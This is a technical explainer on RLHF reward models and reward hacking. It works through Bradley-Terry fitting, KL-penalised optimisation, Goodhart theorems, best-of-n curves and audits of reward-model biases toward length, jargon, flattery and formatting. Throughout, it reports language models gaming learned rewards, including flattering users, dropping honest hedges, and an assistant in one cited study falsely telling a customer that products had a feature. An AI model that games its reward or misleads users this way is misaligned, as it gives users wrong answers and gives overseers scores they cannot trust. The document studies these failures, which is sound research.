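# How language models exploit learned reward models, and where poor readability and language mixing come from

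## What a reward model measures and how it is used in training

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Training on a large body of text makes it fluent, but continuing a web page is a different task from answering a question well, so developers train the model further before releasing it as a chatbot. When a program can check the result of a task, as in arithmetic, they can reward the model for getting it right. Most chatbot requests can't be checked this way, so developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead. People compare answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

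The score thus predicts a person's choice, and that choice can be wrong. For example, when a user asks for the capital of Kazakhstan, a person comparing answers might prefer "The capital is Almaty", which is confident but has been false since 1997, to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it is Astana", which is hesitant but correct. Confident mistakes are common. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how language models express doubt, found that 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge.

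### The four steps of RLHF

The standard recipe still follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the predecessor to ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produced the reference policy, which is the model before reinforcement learning. "Policy" is the field's word for the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

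**Sampling answers.** The policy writes several answers to the same prompt. Raters can only compare the answers they see, so errors can enter even at this step. If none of the samples is simply "The capital is Astana", the comparisons can't show that people like that answer best. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used answers from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning, so the reward model learned little about the kind of text the later policy would write.

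**Collecting comparisons.** Raters then say which answers they prefer, and these choices are recorded as the preference data. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. More recent projects use more people per pair. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" and wrote a sentence or two explaining why. They could search the internet but not consult a language model.

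A rater who skips the search and knows neither city may well pick the answer that sounds knowledgeable. The instructions raters receive also affect what the reward model learns. The InstructGPT team prioritized helpfulness when it gathered training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when it evaluated the finished models, because these were what it really cared about. A rater could therefore follow the training instructions faithfully and still teach the reward model a different standard from the one used in the final evaluation.

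**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. To turn numbers into predicted choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the Almaty answer scores 2.0 and the Astana answer 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will choose Almaty 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a three-point lead would give about 95%.

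Training adjusts the network so that the choices raters made become more probable. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the rater's choice. If the network gave Almaty a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picked Almaty and 1.31 when the rater picked Astana. If 73 raters in 100 pick Almaty, the average loss is lowest when Almaty scores almost exactly one point higher than Astana. A reward model that fit the raters' choices perfectly would therefore give the false answer the higher score.

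Only the differences between scores matter. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that adding the same amount to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore means that raters would probably choose this answer over one with a lower score, not that the answer is correct or even acceptable.

The recorded choice also leaves out the rater's reason, so the network has to find some feature of the text that accounts for the choice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a widely used family of open reward models, reports that reward models tended to rely on accidental cues such as text format when the training data mixed pairs that reflected opposite preferences.

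**Training the policy.** In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The commonest choice of algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. Training seeks the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π writes to it, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and E denotes the average over many prompts and answers. π₀ is the reference policy, and KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback-Leibler distance between π and π₀. To compute it, take the ratio of each answer's probability under π to its probability under π₀, and average the logarithm of that ratio over the policy's own answers. The distance is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the penalty for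 each unit of distance.

Suppose the reference policy gives the Almaty and Astana answers equally often, for an average score of 1.5. Shifting to 90% Almaty raises the average to 1.9, at a KL distance of 0.37. This 0.4 gain outweighs the KL penalty when β is 0.1 (a penalty of 0.04) but not when β is 2 (a penalty of 0.74).

Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't indicate which direction is better. In the example, a move to 90% Astana would incur the same penalty.

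### Four quantities and the gaps between them

Discussions of RLHF often run together four things that can come apart on a single answer.

- Whether the task was done is a fact about the answer. Kazakhstan's capital is Astana, so the hesitant answer succeeds and the confident one fails.
- What the user would endorse on reflection takes in more than that, including how far the answer's tone matched its reliability and what came of acting on it.
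- What a rater picks in a short comparison is a judgement made quickly, usually by someone who didn't ask the question and won't live with the answer.
- What the reward model predicts is a number computed from the text alone.

The true objective, meaning what the designers want from an answer, lies in the first two. RLHF trains on the last.

Success at the task and endorsement on reflection differ most clearly when every available answer is wrong. A check for correctness gives the same mark to the wrong answers "The capital is Almaty" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it is Almaty". The second would serve a user better because it gives them a reason to look the matter up. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to set a standard for reward models that are competent at the task. Such a model should score a plain right answer highest, then a hedged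 right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer lowest.

A rater's quick judgement can differ from their judgement on reflection when the answer itself shapes what they expect. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation, before the customer had found out what the purchase was like. They scored true utility separately: −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and a positive score if the product was suitable, with cheaper choices scoring higher. Satisfaction rose steadily through training while true utility fell below zero. In one case, the trained assistant told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did. The customers and raters in the training runs were language models, so the result demonstrates the mechanism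 but doesn't measure how often it would fool people.

The two sources of error that matter most here are raters misjudging answers and the reward model mispredicting raters. The penalty for hedged wording shows how raters' errors carry over into the reward model's scores. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters were biased against hedged wording. A reward model in the same study mostly reproduced this bias, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86.

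The same study may show the second gap. Raters chose plain statements only 9% more often than statements with added emphasis ("I'm certain that..."), yet the reward model scored the emphatic ones at just 0.82, which is 3.2 points below the plain ones. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that difference would correspond to choosing the plain statement about 96% of the time. The comparison is loose because the scores and the human choices come from different texts, but the reward model seems to have exaggerated a mild preference.

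Newer reward models still penalize hedging. Fein and colleagues compared the scores of answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" with those of answers that began "The answer is". All five reward models they tested preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

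Raters do have some reason to mark down hesitation. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a rater who cannot check the facts does somewhat better by distrusting hedged answers. This rule fails on the Kazakhstan pair, and a policy can satisfy it by deleting its hedges without getting any more answers right.

### How often raters and reward models agree

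Agreement rates roughly indicate the size of these gaps. Among the InstructGPT contractors in 2022, two raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and the reward models agreed with the raters they had learned from on 72.4%. Random guessing would agree with a rater half the time, excluding ties.

Three studies from 2026 give more recent figures. Lv, Zhou and colleagues, in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had experts compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports and trained a model to write marking criteria that would reproduce the experts' choices. Li, Huang and colleagues, in *DualEval*, used a reward model trained on more than five million human preference pairs from Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people judged pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten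 of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later.

| Study | Agreement between human judgements | Agreement of learned scorer with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 72.6%; 77.3% among a separate group of raters | 72.4%; 69.6% for raters outside the training data |
| Lv and colleagues, 2026 | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | no figure | roughly 68–81%, depending on the subject; lower for a public reward model |
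| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 | 68.0%, same person after three days | 58.8% for existing reward models; 72.8% for one trained on these users' choices |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the pairs differ in difficulty. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each query, so the choices are close. In the memory study, the scorers were given only pairs with a clear preference, and people's own consistency was 73.9% on choices they had first called "much better". Filtering can also raise agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted agreement coefficient of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but only after keeping the three most similar ratings for each pair and discarding pairs on which even those were far apart. The range for Li and colleagues is indirect. It shows how often their statistical model of chatbots' abilities matched the reward model's verdicts,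 and they describe the reward model's own agreement with people as comparable.

A reward model can agree with raters more often than the raters agree with one another. Suppose 80 raters in 100 would choose answer A. Two raters drawn at random agree 68% of the time, but a model that always picks A agrees with a random rater 80% of the time. Lv and colleagues therefore set the limit too low when they treat the agreement between their experts as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. A reward model that agrees with raters as often as they agree with one another, like InstructGPT's, may still have plenty left to learn about their preferences.

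Raters' choices may also be too unstable to be worth predicting. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings are opinions made up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority judgment of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters failed to notice when experimenters had reversed their recorded choices, and reward models trained on unstable labels looked normal on the standard metrics. Even perfect agreement would not close the first gap, because raters can all agree on a wrong answer such as Almaty.

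### Rule-based rewards

A rule-based reward needs neither raters nor a reward model. A program compares the answer with a known correct one, or runs code against tests, and returns a number. The rule in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, where the developer chooses the penalty λ. A model with probability p of being right scores p − λ(1 − p) on average by answering, which is better than saying "I don't know" only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and 99% when λ is 100. In the ordinary version λ is 0, so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know".

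Under a rule that looks only for the city, "Astana" earns the full reward with or without a hedge, and "Almaty" earns none however confident it sounds, so neither of the two gaps arises. But such rules cover fewer tasks. Wang and colleagues note that they suit mathematics, logic and competitive programming, while the pace or plot of a story still needs human judgement. The reward is also unaffected by anything the rule doesn't check, including whether a person can follow the reasoning that led to the answer. As this report later shows, language mixing, in which a model switches between languages unasked, occurs mainly with rule-based rewards, which were used to train its best-known case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

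### Over-optimisation, reward hacking and shortcuts

The score that training maximises, whether it comes from a reward model or a rule, is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true objective. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through a flaw in the reward instead of through better work. A shortcut is a feature of answers that makes this possible, such as length, flattery or, in the Kazakhstan example, the lack of a hedge.

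Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the proxy reward keeps rising but the true objective falls, usually after both have improved for a while. A policy can learn shortcuts well before this stage, but it may still improve overall if it is also learning to give better answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's online textbook, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Developers can detect overfitting by testing on fresh prompts, because the score drops. An over-optimised policy can keep its high score on fresh prompts because it has become better at earning that score. Detecting the decline in quality requires a different measure, such as a new round of human judgement or a check of the facts. Over-optimisation is therefore easy to miss in practice. *The Alignment Ceiling*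 (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) describes a common working assumption among engineers that the model is getting better as long as the reward is going up.

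## Theory: why raising a good predictor of preference can make answers worse

A reward model learns mostly from an early policy's answers. Training then moves the policy towards whatever scores highly, which may include kinds of answer that hardly ever appeared in the reward model's training comparisons. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that by changing the policy's answers, optimisation also changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

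This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart for his 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about university audits in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective. The law is only a rule of thumb. Some measures remain good when they become targets, and the law doesn't specify the conditions under which a measure will fail. For RLHF, a little mathematics can supply those conditions.

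### The policy that training aims for

RLHF maximises the average score minus β times the KL distance from the reference policy π₀. For a single prompt, the policy that does this best is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In words, it multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective for any policy π gives

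E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second term is at most zero, because a KL distance is never negative, and it equals zero only when π equals π*. Gans (2026) derives the same formula using calculus in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writing λ for β.

Under this formula, a weak penalty can greatly magnify a preference. If one answer scores higher than another by Δ, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving the first rather than the second by exp(Δ/β). In the Kazakhstan example, the reference policy gave the two answers equally often, and the Almaty answer scored 1.0 higher, meaning that about 73% of raters would choose it. At β = 1, the best policy also gives the Almaty answer about 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to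 1.

The formula describes the policy that the objective favors, which actual training only approximates. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can't adjust each answer's probability independently, and a training run stops after a limited number of steps.

### A worked example

This example adapts one by Gans. For some prompt, the reference policy gives a strong answer 49% of the time, a middling answer 49% of the time, and a poor answer that flatters the user 2% of the time. The answers' true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% quality and 40% flattery. Only the poor answer flatters, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

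This reward model is excellent by ordinary standards. When two answers from the reference policy differ, it scores the better one higher 92% of the time, because nearly all such pairs consist of the strong answer and the middling one. Score and quality correlate at 0.82 across the reference policy's answers.

Applying the formula at three strengths of penalty gives these results:

| Policy | Strong answer | Middling answer | Flattering answer | Mean quality | Mean score | KL distance |
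|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% | under 0.1% | 86% | 0.47 | 0.63 | 3.05 |

The mean score rises at every step, while quality peaks near β = 0.09 and then falls. At first, the policy mostly replaces middling answers with strong ones, which raises both score and quality. Once the middling answers have almost disappeared, the score can rise further only by replacing strong answers with flattering ones. As β approaches zero, the policy produces flattering answers every time and mean quality falls to 0.4.

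The turning point follows from a general rule. As 1/β increases, mean quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and quality among the policy's current answers. Covariance has the same sign as correlation, so a little more optimisation raises mean quality as long as better answers still tend to score higher. The correlation falls from 0.82 in the untrained policy to 0.13 at β = 0.1 and −0.75 at β = 0.05. By the same rule, the mean score never falls, because its rate of change is the covariance of the score with itself, which is its variance and can't be negative.

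### Proxies that can never mislead

A proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation would avoid this outcome, but such proxies hardly exist. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise its average while lowering the average true reward. They prove that if the available policies include an open set, which roughly means room to nudge every probability in any direction, then an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exception is a reward that is the same for every policy, which is useless for training.

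Even a proxy that ranks every answer correctly can fail this test. Suppose the qualities are still 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. A policy that gives the strong answer half the time and the poor answer the other half has a mean quality and a mean score of 0.65. Always giving the middling answer instead raises the mean score to 0.8 but lowers the mean quality to 0.6. To rule out all such cases, the gaps between scores must be proportional to the gaps in quality.

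The theorem may not apply to a real language model. It assumes a finite number of situations and actions, which is reasonable for text of limited length. It also assumes that the set of possible policies contains an open set, which is a stronger assumption. This holds if policies can assign any probabilities to answers, but a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can't adjust each probability separately. Skalse and colleagues show that some restricted sets of policies do allow useful unhackable proxies, as does any finite set containing policies that behave differently.

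Their example of a finite set is a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, all equally valuable to its owner. Rewarding it for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it can't increase this reward by cleaning fewer rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning only the attic is unsafe, because it would earn more by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms.

The bigger limitation is that the definition counts every pair of policies, including pairs that training would never move between. The correctly ordered scores above put the answers in the same order as quality does, so the covariance between scores and quality can't be negative, and the mean quality of the policy that training aims for never falls as the penalty weakens. Skalse and colleagues caution that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their claim that learned rewards are almost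 certainly hackable is well supported, but their conclusion that these rewards therefore can't be safely optimised requires a very strict meaning of "safely".

### Correlation with quality at the start

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that the proxy correlates positively with the true reward across the behaviour of a starting policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. They say that reward hacking has occurred when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

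In the worked example, the policy at β = 0.02 is hacking by this definition, because its quality, 0.47, is below the untrained policy's 0.74. The policy at β = 0.05 is over-optimised, because it is past the peak, but it isn't hacking.

One test case is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want shorter commutes and reward average speed, a sensible proxy because the two go together in ordinary traffic. The trained cars learned to block the highway's on-ramps, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so nothing in their behaviour showed that average speed could rise while commutes got longer. The same thing happened in a language-model test that used a larger reward model as the true reward. Training without a penalty cut the true reward from 16.37 to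 9.16, even though the proxy had correlated with it at the start.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much a given correlation guarantees. For a correlation ρ,

(gain in quality)/σ_q ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (gain in score)/σ_r − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

Here σ_q and σ_r are the standard deviations of quality and score under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² also measures how far the policy has moved. It averages the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) rather than its logarithm, then subtracts 1, so it is much more sensitive than KL distance to answers that used to be rare.

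In the worked example, the guaranteed minimum for mean quality is close to the actual value when β = 0.1 (0.80 against 0.82) and when β = 0.05 (0.78 for both). At β = 0.02 the guaranteed minimum is 0.44, which is below the untrained level, so the guarantee does not rule out training making answers worse.

The theorem needs two premises. The first is that the trained policy gives no answer that was impossible for the reference policy. Language models satisfy this, since they normally give every possible text at least a tiny probability. The second is the positive correlation, which Laidlaw and colleagues expect of any reward model that fits well on the reference policy's answers. Their expectation is plausible if "true reward" means what raters prefer. If it means what is correct and useful, the raters' mistakes also weaken the correlation, and on a prompt like the Kazakhstan question the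 correlation can be negative from the start.

Even when both premises hold, the guarantee is useful only for policies that stay close to the starting policy. χ² is at least exp(KL) − 1, so a KL distance of 10 implies a χ² above 22,000. With a correlation of 0.82, the mean score would then have to rise by about 85 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

### Low error on the training data

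Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on held-out comparisons. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a low average error doesn't ensure a good policy. For any permitted error above zero, there are data distributions on which a reward model can stay within that error and still lead training to a bad policy. The paper also finds that the problem can persist when training penalises distance from a reference policy.

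The reason is that an average counts each answer in proportion to how often it appears. If the flattering answer in the worked example had an original probability of one in a million instead of one in fifty, its contribution to the average error would be 20,000 times smaller, and a test set would almost never include it. But its score would still be the highest, and it would overtake the strong answer once the penalty weight β fell below about 0.008. The threshold in the original example was 0.031, so making the flattering answer 20,000 times rarer lowers the threshold only about fourfold.

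A sufficiently small average error does guarantee a policy nearly as good as the best one if every possible answer appears in the data with at least some minimum probability, because the error must then be small on every answer. This guarantee is of little use for text. There are so many possible answers that the minimum probability is tiny, and the average error would have to be too small for any test to measure.

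The theorem shows only that accurate reward models can have harmful flaws, not that they usually do. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) provides some indirect evidence. It used various open reward models to choose the best of 32 answers from a Llama 3 model. Reward models with similar accuracy on a standard benchmark led to noticeably different results on the task, so accuracy didn't capture everything that mattered under optimisation.

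### Rare answers with extreme scores

The KL penalty is supposed to discourage the model from using rare answers. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as true quality plus an error, and show that whether the penalty works depends heavily on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

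In a heavy-tailed case, the chance that an answer scores above t might be 1/t³. A policy can then raise its mean score by more than 1 if it gives answers scoring above 100 one time in a hundred, at a KL distance of about 0.08. It can gain just as much by giving answers that score above 10,000 one time in ten thousand, at a distance of only about 0.002. By giving even higher-scoring answers even more rarely, the policy can raise its mean score by any amount with almost no KL penalty. If the chance were exp(−t) instead, a gain of 1 would require a distance of about 0.94 by the first method and 1.0 by the second, so using more extreme answers would not reduce the penalty.

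When the errors are heavy-tailed and quality is light-tailed, some policies have an enormous mean score and almost no KL distance from the reference policy, but no higher quality than it. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They prove that such policies exist, but training may not find them. They think it more likely that the score and the KL distance would both keep growing, in which case quality might still improve.

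Heavy tails also seem uncommon in the two open reward models tested, which have 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though one plot, for random text, was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting, since using the best result 1% of the time would have raised the mean score by less than 0.03, at a KL distance of about 13. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and both models are small by current standards, so larger ones could behave differently. A reward with a fixed maximum can't have a heavy upper tail.

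Without heavy tails, the KL distance does limit the damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows, using a standard inequality, that if all errors lie within a range of width M, the amount by which the mean score overstates mean quality can grow by at most M · √(KL/2). Quality can still fall within this limit, as it does in the worked example, where the scores are bounded and no tail is heavy.

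### Errors that do and don't line up with high scores

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises mean quality without limit if quality and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit. In the reweighting formula, the multiplier exp((quality + error)/β) splits into exp(quality/β) times exp(error/β). Independence means that good and bad answers are equally prone to every size of error, so the second factor has the same average at every level of quality and cancels out. Mean quality then rises just as it would if the score contained no error.

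The policy's mean score still becomes too optimistic, because a high score is partly due to the reward model happening to overrate the answer. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. Answers can improve even when their scores are inflated, just as an auction winner can overpay and still own something valuable. Only a particular kind of error in the reward model makes the answers worse.

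Independence is the least realistic premise in these results. Kwa and colleagues say it seems not to hold in practice, because the reward models they tested look light-tailed, yet quality still declines in experiments with simulated judges. They suggest that high-error answers may share features that make them worse, as flattery does in the worked example. They also leave open that a better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or that the reward models used in the simulated-judge experiments may have had heavy tails.

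Strong optimisation can make answers worse even when the reward model's errors average to zero. Suppose a policy gives good answers, with quality 1, half the time and bad answers, with quality 0, the other half. The reward model always scores good answers 1, and it scores bad answers −2 or 2 equally often. The average error is zero for both kinds, but only bad answers receive the highest score, so strong optimisation drives quality to 0.

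Other errors do no harm, whatever their size. Wahi's example is a score that equals true quality plus a constant. The constant multiplies every answer's probability by the same factor, so dividing by Z cancels it. The constant can differ between prompts, which is fortunate because comparisons don't determine it. Multiplying every score by the same positive number is nearly as harmless, because it has the same effect as changing β.

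The sign of an error matters as much as its size. If flattery lowered the score by 0.4 instead of raising it, the flattering answer would score −0.16. The error would be just as large, but optimisation would make the answer less likely, and mean quality would rise steadily towards 0.9.

### Possible curves for best-of-n

The same reasoning applies to best-of-n, which does not train the policy. It samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so a larger n means stronger optimisation. In the worked example, mean quality rises from 0.74 with one sample to 0.84 with four, then falls to 0.76 with 16, 0.54 with 64 and 0.40 with 256. With 256 samples, at least one answer is almost always flattering.

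Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the shapes such curves can take. They rank the reference policy's answers by score and examine how true quality varies along the ranking. On average, best-of-n keeps an answer n/(n + 1) of the way up the ranking, so four samples reach the 80th percentile and 99 samples reach the 99th. As n grows, the result depends more on the very top of the ranking.

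They describe four ways quality can change as answers move up the ranking: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. If quality rises all the way up, taking more samples always helps, even when the score values are badly wrong. If quality drops near the top, taking enough samples will eventually make the answers worse.

Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve can turn at most once, but this needs the extra condition that quality changes direction no more than once along the ranking. If the worked example also included a superb answer with the highest score and a probability of one in 100,000, quality would rise, fall and then rise again.

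The rise and fall occurs with real reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) plots accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, against the number of samples. With several reward models choosing the answer, accuracy first improves and then declines.

Whether quality rises at all depends on where the score's errors are. Wahi works through a case with five possible answers and two faulty scores. The first overrates two poor answers that together make up 4% of the reference policy's output. With this score, exponential reweighting raises mean quality from 0.31 to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 at the strongest setting. The second overrates a worthless answer that the reference policy already gives half the time, and quality falls from the start.

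An error on a common answer can therefore do harm before the policy has moved far. In another of Wahi's examples, three answers are equally likely and equally good, but the score overrates one by a point. Moving the policy away from the overrated answer, to a KL distance of 0.28, reduces the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15. Moving it towards that answer raises the average overestimate to 0.40 at a distance of only 0.013.

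## Audits of reward models: which surface features they favour before any policy is trained

The harm from optimising against a reward model depends on which answers it overrates. Researchers can look for these errors before anyone trains a policy by scoring texts with the reward model and comparing the results with people's choices. Most of these audits test surface features, such as length or bold type, which can change without making an answer more correct or useful.

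### Comparing two versions of one answer

To test whether a reward model favours a feature, auditors have a language model change only that feature in an answer, then compare the scores of the matched pair. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why simply comparing the average scores of answers with and without the feature can mislead. If negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, that comparison will make a reward model that penalises typos and ignores tone seem to favour positive reviews.

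In practice the rewriter changes other things too. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos when it changes the tone. The RATE method therefore rewrites twice, once to add the feature and once to remove it, and compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites correct the typos, so the corrections cancel out. This works if the rewriter makes the same kinds of accidental change in both directions, and if those changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present.

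*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test five features. One of its sample pairs answers a question about the health benefits of exercise. The plain version says that exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight". The jargon version begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and later mentions "adipocyte lipolysis".

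Suppose a reward model scores the plain version 1.2 and the jargon version 1.9. The pair counts towards the skew rate, the share of pairs in which the version with the feature (here, jargon) gets the higher score. If two of three people who read both versions choose the plain one, the pair also counts towards the miscalibration rate, the share of pairs in which the version with the higher score is not the one most readers choose.

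An audit needs both the skew rate, which is how often the response with the feature is chosen, and the rate at which the reward model disagrees with people. If people and the reward model each chose jargon half the time, but always on different questions, their skew rates would match even though they disagreed on every pair. The reward model's skew rate should match people's, which may be far from 50% if they have good reason to like the feature.

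### Five features compared with human choices

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness, using 100 human-judged pairs of answers for each. The questions for the first three came from Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a fault. GPT-4o wrote and rewrote all the answers.

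The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Overall, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. All four were trained on the same set of about 80,000 comparisons, so their shared tendencies may not be typical of reward models in general.

Reward models and people differed least on lists. The reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, but people chose it only 33.7% of the time.

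For jargon, the skew rate was 47.5% for reward models and 20.9% for people. Without the human figure for comparison, 47.5% would look neutral. If the reward models' choices were unrelated to people's, the two would disagree on about 49% of pairs at these rates. They actually disagreed on more than 50%, so the reward models followed human judgement on jargon no better than chance. Disagreement was also above 50% for vagueness, but the researchers cast those human votes themselves because the questions needed expertise.

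For sycophancy, the reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. The models and people disagreed on about 40% of pairs, though much of this may be noise in the human votes. The study's agreement measure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so three raters choosing at random would average 75%. The actual raters averaged 74.1% on sycophancy and 71.9% on length. Tie votes make this comparison rough, but the human majority on any one of these pairs is clearly unreliable. People's overall preference against longer answers is better supported, since they chose the longer answer only 33.7% of the time.

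The pairs are imperfectly matched. In the sample pair for length, the longer answer adds that aerobic exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day, which is new information. The appendix also gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but it leaves some doubt about how the unstructured versions were made.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also checked 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. Raters had chosen the answer structured as a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was, and the answer containing jargon 54.4% of the time when only one did. On the matched pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

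Three chatbots from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had a different weakness. When prompted to act as judges, they chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time.

### Bold type, lists and emoji

Formatting allows a cleaner test because an auditor can remove it without changing the words. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, made 200 pairs this way for each of six features. The table shows how often each scorer chose the formatted version for three of those features, counting ties as half.

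| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
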